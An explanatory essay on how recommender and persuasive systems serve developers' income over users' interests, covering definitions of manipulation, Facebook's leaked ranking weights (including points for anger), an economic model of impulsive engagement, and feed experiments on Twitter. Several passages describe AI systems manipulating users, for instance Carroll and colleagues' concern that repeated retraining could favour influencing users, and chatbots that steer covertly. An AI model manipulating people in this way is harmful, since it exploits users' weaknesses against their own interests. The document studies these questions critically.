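# Manipulation by recommender and persuasive systems: developers' interests against users' interests

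## How a developer's interests and a user's interests come apart

A recommender system is software that predicts how a user will respond to each item it could show and chooses or orders the items accordingly. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube, Netflix, Spotify and Amazon all depend on one. A persuasive system is software built or instructed to change what its users believe, want or do, such as a fitness coaching app or a chatbot instructed to sell products. The companies behind these systems earn money from what users do, which is only loosely related to what is good for them.

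A person opens a video app for five minutes before starting the laundry and closes it an hour later. Nobody forced her to stay, and she may have enjoyed most of what she saw. The company benefits from the longer visit because it can show her more advertisements. Whether she benefits depends on whether she was resting or putting off a chore, and whether she would have agreed to the hour beforehand, neither of which the app records. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper on chatbots, uses nearly the same example and treats the neglected laundry as a harm that looks trivial on any one evening, though such evenings can add up to years of scrolling.

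The developer of such an app builds and trains the system, and the deployer offers it to users and sets its instructions. The same firm usually does both for a social media feed, but a shop that puts another firm's chatbot on its website is only the deployer.

### What each business model pays for

Advertisers pay for attention, so a developer with advertising income gains when sessions grow longer or more frequent. That suits the user as long as she stays because the material is worth her time, and advertising also spares her a fee. *Push and Pull* (2024), a paper on how to measure people's control over their own attention, presents the critics' view that a person who does not pay is herself the product, and the defenders' reply that free services reach the poorest people. Both views can be right. If a user does not pay for an expensive service, somebody else does, and how much control she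 gives up in return depends partly on how closely the payer's wishes match hers.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a user at work who opens a music app wanting calm music. The app plays one track after another until she intervenes, and the platform earns more the longer that takes. Suppose, for illustration, that lively music runs for ten tracks on average before she stops it, and calm music for five. If she always presses play, a recommender that maximises the number of tracks will keep offering lively music. She can change this only by refusing lively music often enough. If she accepts it with probability f, it yields 10f tracks on average, which is less than five when f is under one half. In the paper's notation the condition is f(a) < α(a)/α(b), where a is the content that holds her longer, b is the content she came for, and 1/α is the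 average length of a run. She has to correct the mismatch herself, and this is harder when other users with the opposite taste have shaped what the app offers by default.

Longer sessions do not always bring in more advertising income. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) models an app that switches to extremely addictive content. Each session lengthens, but the content repels users and they start fewer new sessions. A developer who takes return visits into account therefore has a commercial reason to limit how addictive the content is. However, in the same model, a competitor that still shows interesting but less addictive content may respond by cutting its advertisements, and may give up so much profit to win engagement that people use its app more than before. These users see fewer advertisements but spend more time on the app, which may or may not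 leave them better off.

A subscription service earns money when users renew, and an extra hour of viewing brings in nothing directly. The developer's income therefore aligns with the user's good when she makes an informed decision to renew. *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025) argues that a subscription also shields paying users from advertising and so weakens the link between revenue and a worse product. The developer's and user's interests diverge when she forgets that she is paying or cannot work out how to cancel. According to the philosopher Michael Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel, which designers call a roach motel, has the function of locking users in. It is a standard example of a dark pattern, an interface feature that leads users into choices they would not otherwise make. A subscription company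 may also try to increase engagement if heavy users are the ones who renew.

Whether users do better under advertising or subscription depends on how much the advertisements degrade the service. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models this mathematically for chatbot platforms. If advertising degrades the product only mildly, strong advertising returns can leave users broadly better off than a pure subscription would. If the degradation is severe, the users at the top of the model's range can lose even if the platform gives everyone its highest quality. In the model, a slightly tighter cap on advertising raises social welfare, defined as users' surplus plus the platform's profit, only when the degradation parameter exceeds (1 + 2√2)/4, or about 0.957, a level the paper calls extreme. Because the platform's lost profit counts against the cap, a cap can benefit users without raising social welfare.

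Commissions reward completed sales. The buyer's and seller's interests align when the buyer needs something and the system finds her a good match, but they conflict when a more expensive product pays a higher commission or when she would do best to buy nothing. *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges* (Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, 2020) notes that an online shop may define a good recommendation as one that leads to a purchase, and that a news site may use clicks as a proxy. Under the shop's definition, good advice not to buy can never count as a success. A hotel-booking system designed to support the traveller's decision would have to consider her goals and her ability to choose, which are much harder to measure than bookings.

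### How a recommender works

These incentives shape the order in which the software shows items. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical article on feeds and authenticity, draws on a description of the process in stages by the researchers Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. Moderation removes or flags items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. Ranking scores each candidate on how engaging it is likely to be. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole, for instance so that one creator does not fill it.

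The ranking score is usually a weighted sum of predicted user actions. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray offer this simplified version:

Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P stands for a predicted probability, and dwell time is the time a user spends on an item, measured here in minutes. In an invented example, a recipe video has a 20% chance of a like, 2% of a comment and 1% of a share, with an expected dwell time of 0.5 minutes. Its score is 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 2.00 = 2.36. A clip of two cooks quarrelling over the recipe has a 5% chance of a like, 15% of a comment and 5% of a share, with an expected dwell time of 0.6 minutes. It ranks higher, with a score of 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.50 + 2.40 = 3.40, although users are four times as likely to like the recipe video. The clickbait penalty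 reverses the order only if the system predicts a chance above roughly 10% that the quarrel clip is clickbait.

X, formerly Twitter, is a working example of the same structure. Its engineers announced the release of the feed's code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X (2026) explains in its description of a May update that the feed draws candidates both from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform. A model adapted from the language model Grok-1 then predicts the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, including replying, reposting and dwelling on a post. Muting, blocking and reporting are also among the fifteen, and carry negative weights. X adds that it has removed all hand-made rules for judging a post's relevance, and that the model infers relevance from the user's history of engagement.

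Negative weights give users some say in what they see. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* points out that an earlier version of Twitter's formula weighted predicted negative feedback heavily, so a user could improve her feed by spending a little time marking what she did not want. It also notes that platforms change their weights often, and that Twitter did so once shortly after releasing its code. Feeds are therefore not built for engagement alone, but these penalties depend on displeasure that users express at the time. The woman with the laundry never pressed "not interested", and the formula does not account for the regret she felt after closing the app.

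Users' responses to what the system showed them become data for training its next version. If videos of cooks quarrelling draw comments, the next model predicts more comments for quarrels and ranks them higher, while viewers who would have preferred recipes see fewer of them and so produce less data showing that preference. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) raise a more worrying possibility in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. Even if each model only predicts the next response, repeated retraining and tuning might favour ways of influencing users that improve the platform's metrics over the long run, without any engineer intending it. The paper does not claim to have observed this on any platform.

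### Revealed, stated and reflective preferences

A person's revealed preferences are what her behaviour suggests she wants, her stated preferences are what she says she wants when asked, and her reflective preferences are those she would stand by after thinking about them. Feeds rely mostly on revealed preferences, which users supply in large quantities without effort.

It is hard to tell what users want from their behaviour, however. Brown imagines a user who skips one video and then watches another for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos and want more, or this one may merely have caught his eye although he considers the whole genre a waste of time. He may have watched it out of hatred, or stopped scrolling because his spouse was talking to him. The log contains the same twelve seconds in every case. Brown traces the objection to the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that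 no one can reliably infer what people prefer from their choices alone.

To describe reflective preferences, Brown borrows a distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A first-order desire is a desire for something, such as another video. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting to want something or wishing not to want it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug and wants to be free of that desire, but takes the drug anyway. Brown argues that recommenders produce milder versions of this conflict by design, because they rely on signals that correlate poorly with second-order desires.

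Brown's best evidence is an experiment in which the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let participants set screen-time limits on their own phones that were difficult to override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Many people therefore use their phones more than they would choose to in advance. But the other 84% of screen time remained, which suggests that most phone use is closer to what people would choose on reflection. The totals also don't separate the effect of a ranking formula from that of friends or boredom.

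*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents an economic model in which each user has two selves, an impulsive "system 1" and a long-run "system 2", and treats the long-run self's preferences as the user's actual ones. That assumption is contestable, because someone who planned to work and watched a comedy instead may be glad of it the next day. Stated preferences are fallible too. People like to report respectable tastes, and Brown notes that psychologists have found that some preferences form only when someone asks about them. Long-run, stated and revealed preferences (those inferred from behaviour) are all imperfect measures of what is good for the user, but revealed preferences match the developer's income most closely.

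### What counts as manipulation

A gap between the two sets of interests gives a developer a motive to manipulate users, but it doesn't show that manipulation has occurred. Philosophers roughly agree that manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of informing it, but they disagree about almost everything beyond that. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most definitions by whether they stress bypassing reason, trickery or pressure. Definitions that require secrecy have trouble accounting for guilt trips and nagging, which can be done openly, and some philosophers now doubt that a single definition can cover every case.

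*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the most influential definition of manipulation for digital technology, which is hidden influence. To manipulate someone is to influence her decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting her weak points as a decision-maker. The influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking herself what was moving her. A nutrition label is not manipulative by this definition. A cafeteria that puts salad at eye level, so that people take it without thinking, plausibly is, though the benefit may justify it. Personal data make the problem worse because they expose each individual's weak moments. The paper cites internal Facebook documents, reported by an Australian newspaper in 2017, on the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt stressed, anxious,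 useless or a failure. Facebook said it had never used the information to target advertisements at them. Researchers still use the hidden-influence definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, requires both that the steering be covert and that its objective be hidden from the user.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, denies that manipulation must be hidden. He describes Zaire, an expert in online marketing who is about to turn thirty and starts to see advertisements for baby products. She knows why they appear and tries to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk thinks the advertisements openly manipulate her. He also gives an argument that does not rest on intuitions about cases. If manipulation must be hidden, then a car buyer who sees through a salesman's appeal to his pride was not manipulated,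 so whether manipulation occurs depends on the victim's alertness. Policy would then focus more on educating the public and less on restraining manipulators.

This argument is weaker than the cases. Susser and colleagues distinguish attempted from successful manipulation, so they can say the salesman tried to manipulate and failed. Zaire's case is harder for them because the influence works even though she sees it.

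Klenk defines manipulation by carelessness rather than secrecy. On his account, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing so. By 2024 he preferred the word "indifference", since manipulators often plan with great care, and he had loosened the requirement of an aim so that a system's function could satisfy it. His example is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which selects videos for their effect on viewing, regardless of whether the viewer has a reason to watch. The definition therefore covers systems whose designers meant no harm. Its weakness is that it also covers nearly any feed that ranks by engagement, and many parents of small children. Klenk accepts the point about parents, because he uses "manipulation" without moral condemnation, and he concedes that the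 view still has to avoid including too many generative AI systems.

Carroll and colleagues approach the matter as computer scientists who want something they can measure, and they separate four tests.

- **Incentive.** Would influencing the user raise the reward the system receives in training? Researchers can draw a diagram of causes and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the user's beliefs, preferences or behaviour.
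- **Intent.** Can one understand the system as planning, or reasoning about, how the influence serves its objective? This carries no claim about consciousness. It is meant to separate a systematic pattern from an accident.
- **Covertness.** How far is the person unaware of the way in which the system is trying to change her?
- **Harm.** Would she have been better off, on balance, without the influence?

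They find difficulties with using incentive, intent, covertness or harm to define manipulation. A system may have an incentive to manipulate users but never act on it. There is no agreed way to measure intent in software. They think manipulation probably has to be covert, which puts them closer to Susser and colleagues than to Klenk, but they cannot say how much of a system's workings a user must understand before its influence stops being covert. Harm has to be measured against a baseline, which could be a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. The baseline matters most for preference shifts (changes the system causes in what a user wants), because people's tastes also change on their own, often for the better. Calling all intentional influence manipulative would avoid the problem of harm, but it would also include software that orders mathematics exercises so that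 pupils learn more.

Whether the woman's hour in the video app counts as manipulation depends on the account. If she knows that the app queues clips to keep her there, Susser and colleagues have reason to hesitate to call it manipulation, while Klenk does not. Carroll and colleagues would find an incentive, but they would also want evidence about planning and ask what she would otherwise have done that evening. A finding that a system "manipulates" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these definitions the researcher or court used.

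### Persuasion and addiction

Persuasion, in the sense philosophers contrast with manipulation, offers a person reasons that she can examine and reject. The line between persuasion and manipulation differs from the line between reason and feeling. For example, Carroll and colleagues mention graphic pictures of the damage smoking does. Most smokers learn nothing new from these pictures, but the pictures do not seem clearly manipulative. Coercion differs from both persuasion and manipulation because it openly leaves a person only one acceptable option.

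B. J. Fogg, a researcher at Stanford University, named the study of persuasion by machines captology. He observed that people may respond to a computer as a tool, a medium or a social actor, and a chatbot that talks like a friend clearly belongs to the last group. Fogg defined persuasion as an attempt to change attitudes or behaviour without deception or coercion, which excludes lying from persuasive technology. Later researchers, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, used a broader definition that includes any information system that proactively affects behaviour, "in or against the interests of its users". The broader definition fits commercial products better, since a company can build the same reminder or friendly voice to serve users' interests or to work against them.

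Addiction concerns a person's control over her own behavior over time, whatever the cause of the problem. A smoker can be addicted to cigarettes despite a plain warning on the packet, and a shopper can be manipulated by a false countdown clock into a single purchase without forming a habit. Addiction and manipulation can occur together, as when a system learns over many steps to exploit a weakness and the user develops a compulsion, but evidence of one is not evidence of the other. The screen-time experiment, for example, is good evidence of a self-control problem but doesn't show whether anyone hid anything.

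### Design, deployment and nature

One possible explanation for why a system manipulates its users is its design, meaning the objective and features that the developer built in, such as a ranking score that favours watch time or a queue that never ends. If so, a different objective or interface should remove much of the problem.

Under the deployment explanation, the conflict of interests comes from the operator's choices about what a system is for and what instructions it receives. The same chatbot might then advise one company's customers fairly and mislead another's.

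According to the nature explanation, manipulation comes from properties that all recommender and persuasive systems share, whoever builds or runs them. If so, better objectives and more scrupulous operators could reduce manipulation but not eliminate it.

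## Facebook's ranking formula and the weight given to anger

In January 2018 Facebook changed the goal of its News Feed, the personalised stream of posts in its app. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, leaked more than 1,300 documents in 2021, which let outsiders compare its public reasons for the change with its internal ones. The documents also showed many of the weights in the ranking formula, including the points for an angry-face reaction.

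### The goals of the 2018 change

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping users find relevant content to encouraging "more meaningful social interactions", Fortune (2018) reported. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed at the time, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would predict which posts were likely to start conversations and place them higher. Facebook said the change was for users' well-being, citing research which suggested that contact with friends and family was good for people and that passively watching videos was not. Zuckerberg expected users to spend less time on Facebook as a result. According to Nieman Lab, he told investors that the company's changes had already cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day.

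Facebook had another reason, which it publicised less. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on the leaked documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017. Users had also been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and staff feared that they would eventually leave. In an internal training video, an employee said Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. The two motives are compatible, and Zuckerberg partly acknowledged the commercial one. WGBH (2018) quotes him as writing that time spent interacting with people in the feed was "more profitable" than time spent passively consuming. Giving up some passive viewing was therefore a smaller commercial loss than the figure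 of 50 million hours suggests.

Staff's later assessments of the change are better evidence of its purpose than any announcement. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes a November 2019 research note in which Facebook staff called the change "beneficial for most metrics", including daily users, revenue and time spent on the News Feed. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, but the two accounts may refer to different measures, since people also spend time on Facebook outside the feed. In April 2018 the company found that the change was reducing the number of daily users of its Android app in India. Staff estimated that recommending more video could make up the loss, and by September Facebook was mixing more video into the feed in 11 countries. Bringing back video in response to a drop in Indian users suggests that well-being was not the deciding test.

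### How the points worked

The News Feed team settled on its new measure, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, in November 2017, and then had little more than a month to decide how much a like or a comment should count. According to Metz, the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. Staff also used data from experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts each kind of feedback would lead people to write. Despite the measure's name, the weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting.

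For the first half of 2018, Metz gives these values:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare counted if it included a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz report most of the same values but give some event replies a value of 30.

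Facebook used the points to measure success, and it ordered the feed to collect as many as possible. Leaving out messages, event replies and the penalties for bad content, the ranking score looks roughly like this:

Score = r × [1 × P(like) + 5 × P(reaction) + 5 × P(plain reshare) + 30 × P(significant comment or reshare)]

Here r is the multiplier for closeness, taken as 1 for friends. Suppose one of a user's friends posts a photo of a new puppy, and another posts an article about higher parking charges. The system predicts a 40% chance that the user will like the puppy photo, a 6% chance of a "love" reaction and a 1% chance of a significant comment. For the parking article, it predicts a 5% chance of a like, a 12% chance of an "angry" reaction and a 2% chance of a significant comment. Neither post is likely to be reshared.

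- Puppy: 0.40 + (5 × 0.06) + (30 × 0.01) = 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 1.00
- Parking: 0.05 + (5 × 0.12) + (30 × 0.02) = 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.25

The parking article ranks first. If Facebook sets the weight of the angry reaction to zero and changes nothing else, the article's score drops to 0.65 and the puppy post moves above it. But people who are angry about parking also write comments about it, and if the chance of a significant comment were above about 3.2%, the article would stay first even with anger weighted at zero.

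### Five points for anger, then none

From 2017, before the "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) change, Facebook's ranking formula counted each emoji reaction as five likes. Merrill and Oremus (2021) trace how that weight changed in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. Facebook reasoned that an emoji signals a stronger response than a like because choosing one takes more effort. It also tended to give high weights to features it wanted people to adopt, such as live video, which could count for as much as 600 times the usual amount. The company told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes". Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click the angry face to show that they disliked something, although doing so made Facebook show them more of it.

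Facebook gave the angry face the same weight as the other four new emojis. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the Washington Post for implying, in Merrill and Oremus's article, that anger got a special bonus. Angry reactions were also relatively rare. In 2020 users clicked the angry face 429 million times a week, against 11 billion clicks on "love" and 63 billion likes. At five points each, anger would have earned about 2 billion points a week and "love" 55 billion. But Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry clicks were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news, so the weight helped those posts.

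Facebook cut all reactions to four points in 2018. In 2019 staff proposed reducing the value of several reactions, in some cases to zero, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute. "The voice of caution won out", an employee wrote later, because Facebook did not want to treat some emotions differently from others. Merrill and Oremus do not name the person who made that decision. In 2020 the company cut every reaction to 1.5 points, and that September it set anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. The parking article still ranks above the puppy after both equal cuts, by 1.13 to 0.94 at four points per reaction and by 0.83 to 0.79 at 1.5 points. An equal cut puts the puppy first only if every reaction is worth less than about 0.83 points, which is less than a like. With anger at zero and "love" at two, the puppy ranks first by 0.82 to 0.65. Staff had also considered half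 a point for anger, and Metz quotes a proposal from July 2020 in which they consulted the communications department "to see if one is more externally defendable".

After Facebook cut the weight of the anger reaction to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. This is among the best evidence in the leak that a design choice caused harm, because part of the harm went away when staff changed the design. The anger weight may not account for all of the improvement, since Facebook adjusted other weights in the same round. For instance, it stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes. The finding on activity also complicates the view that Facebook profited at users' expense, since it seems to have kept the anger weight for three years without gaining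 anything from it.

The formula could give harmful posts scores too high for Facebook's penalties to offset. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A common penalty was to halve a post's score, but a post with a score that high still stayed at the top of the feed.

### What staff found, and what Zuckerberg refused

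The MSI change had some of the effects Facebook had promised. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, and several publishers lost traffic. In the first half of 2018, BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% and Breitbart's by 46%, according to the data firm Comscore. But in Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users thought their feeds had got worse.

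Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in the autumn that divisive material was spreading best. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a business interest in the matter, so a Facebook researcher's check is better evidence. The researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. This correlation doesn't show that the comments caused the clicks, since a contentious story might attract both. Still, it means that publishers looking for traffic had little reason to avoid provoking arguments.

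Political parties reached the same conclusion. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own explanations, and they may have blamed the algorithm to excuse their own behavior. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a count by the firm Constella Intelligence, in which insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43% over 15 months. However, that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence, which would have produced many insults under any formula.

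An outside study has a better design because it compares Facebook with a platform that did not make the change. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes this study of American parties' pages on Facebook and Twitter. By the autumn of 2018, engagement with Republican pages had risen on Facebook but not in the same way on Twitter. The researchers thought the ranking change might be responsible, but one of them, Kevin Reuning, said they could not establish the cause without seeing the algorithm.

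The clearest conflict between the interests of Facebook and its users involves "downstream MSI", a part of the formula that raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. Early tests showed that weakening it reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook weakened it for posts about politics and health. Staff also planned to test removing downstream share predictions in countries at risk of violence. The *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, one of the leaked plans, compares this removal over a month with a limit on the speed of resharing and a limit on the length of the chain.

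Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the downstream change to other content. According to her memo of April 2020, he was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced the MSI measure for the sake of well-being, but Zuckerberg's condition put that measure ahead of a fix that staff had proposed for harmful content. In August 2021 the company announced wider tests of a feed that gave predicted comments and shares less weight in ranking political posts.

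### A user with two selves

Facebook's formula could favour anger even if nobody at the company wanted angry users. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which still makes them worse off. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest finish the crisps and kindly refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

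The model's two selves, one impulsive and one reflective, share control of the user as she looks at one item after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, she goes on to the next without thinking about it. If it does not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she still wants more.
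- W is the value of what she would otherwise be doing during that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. The paper calls this moreishness.

Her session has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part includes one item for certain, another with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − q) items. Each is worth v − W to her. After that the reflective self is done, but the impulsive self may not be. One unwanted item follows with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) items. She gets nothing from these and loses W each time. Therefore

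Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness adds to the length and subtracts from the welfare. The reflective self anticipates all this, and she doesn't open the app at all if her expected welfare is negative. The following figures are illustrations with W = 1:

| Content | p | q | v | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
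| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 5/6 | 0.8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish and more valuable | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 6 | 6.5 |

A platform that measures only session length cannot tell whether a ten-item session is worth zero or ten to the user. If it keeps raising p, her sessions get longer and she looks like one of its most devoted users until p passes 5/6, when she abruptly quits and deletes her account.

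More moreish content can still be better for the user, as the last row shows. A gripping documentary may appeal to both selves, and the gain in value can outweigh a few unwanted minutes. The paper proves that if the content with the longest sessions is not the best for the user, it must be more moreish than the best content, or hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item, or both. A series of instructional videos where one short video would have done is an example of the second case. If no available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

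The paper suggests that platforms find out which position they are in by comparing session lengths with satisfaction surveys, and by checking whether fewer people come back. Facebook had both kinds of evidence in 2018, and they conflicted. Users rated their feeds lower, but more of them came every day. In the model, people return only if they expect to benefit. Real users may also return out of habit or because their friends post there, so the daily count is weaker evidence of welfare than it looks. The model also measures engagement by the number of items, whereas Facebook was collecting comments, but the same problem applies because a quick, furious reply and a kind one to a grieving friend could each earn 30 points.

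### Meta's reply, and the limits of a leak

Zuckerberg responded on 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate. *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony* defends the MSI change by saying that Facebook made it knowing people would spend less time on the site. He called the claim that Facebook pushes angry content for profit "deeply illogical", because advertisers do not want their advertisements next to it. He also asked why polarisation was rising in the United States but flat or falling in many countries that use social media just as heavily. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), Nick Clegg, then a Facebook vice-president, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations. He argued that Facebook could reject researchers' proposals without ignoring their research, because the drawbacks of some proposals outweigh the benefits. Later in October,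 Zuckerberg told analysts that the press was using leaked documents selectively "to paint a false picture", as Vanian reported in *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg strikes back at media coverage and Apple* (2021).

The point about advertisers is a good answer to the charge that Facebook set out to make people angry, and the leaked accounts of the ranking changes do not establish that it did. It does not answer the charge that the formula favoured anger and that managers were slow to correct it, because the ranking system can keep promoting angry posts for their comments even though advertisers may dislike them. Clegg's defence fits some of the rejected proposals, but in the downstream case, according to Stepanov's memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to accept a loss of engagement. The comparison between countries is evidence against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation, which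 is a much larger claim than the weights could support.

Leaked documents are strong evidence of what a company's staff knew and proposed, and when. They also establish what the weights were, at least where separate reports agree. They are weaker evidence of what the company as a whole believed. For example, *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that ranking had devalued online friendships and made them worse, and colleagues disagreed in the comments. Haugen chose what to copy, and the journalists and academics who prepared the documents for publication redacted some and withheld others, including two of the five notes in a series explaining the MSI measure. Readers can still check a good deal themselves, because Harvard has since 2023 offered a searchable archive of more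 than 800 of the documents to anyone who registers, according to The Journalist's Resource.

The documents provide the weakest evidence on how the feed affected its users. Staff surveys, complaints from political parties and counts of angry clicks cannot show how the same people would have felt or behaved with a different feed, so later researchers ran experiments that switched the ranking off. The documents also do not settle whether the formula was manipulative. It fits Klenk's account of manipulation well, since it selected posts for the responses they would draw, regardless of users' reasons for responding. Susser and colleagues' account would require evidence that Facebook meant to exploit a weakness, and the record on the anger weight looks more like haste followed by reluctance.

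### Meta's ranking in 2025 and 2026

The weights above are no longer current. The company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, describes its current ranking in *Facebook Feed AI system*, a page it updated on 24 June 2026. Several machine-learning models select and order posts, and the models and their inputs change frequently. The feed may also include suggested posts from accounts that the user does not follow. In an undated description of its ranking, Meta lists predictions similar to those of 2018, such as the chance that a user will comment on a post or that it will start a back-and-forth discussion. Meta also surveys users on whether a post was "worth your time" and uses their answers to predict what else they will find worthwhile, so the ranking takes some account of stated preferences.

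The weights given to these predictions matter as much as which predictions are on the list. A spokeswoman told Merrill and Oremus in October 2021 that the angry reaction still had a weight of zero, but the two reporters noted that Facebook did not publish its weights. Without the current weights, nobody outside the company can work out whether the post about the puppy or the one about parking charges would rank first today.

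## What happens to users when a feed is changed: experiments on Facebook, X and YouTube

Since 2020, several research teams have compared platforms' normal feeds with alternatives, usually a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. One team worked with Meta, which changed the feeds of consenting users. Others worked without the platform's help, paying people to change a setting or install a browser extension, a small program that can read or rearrange a web page. Most teams measured political outcomes, so there is far more evidence about anger and opinions than about lost sleep or wasted time.

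### What Twitter's ranking added to users' own choices

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's feed in February 2023, a few months before Twitter became X. They recruited 806 American users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about these tweets, shown in random order with the two sets mixed.

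The team reported differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers typically vary. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger (political tweets only) | +0.75 |
| Author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
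| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets left readers feeling more of all four emotions in the survey: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. Milli and her colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test whether users come back after a ranking change.

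Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets even in a chronological feed, so the differences in the table show what Twitter's ranking adds to the effect of whom people follow. Users might still prefer the angrier tweets from those accounts, so the team asked them which tweets they wanted to see. They preferred the chronological selection for political tweets but slightly preferred Twitter's ranking across all tweets, so the audit does not show that engagement ranking serves users badly in general. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The company therefore gained users' time, while users gained little overall and got political tweets they valued less.

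The team also simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those from the engagement ranking. But almost all of the improvement came from removing attacks on the user's own political side and tweets by the other side. A Democrat's feed would lose many Republican tweets but keep Democrats' insults about Republicans. Users' feelings about the two parties did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement ranking.

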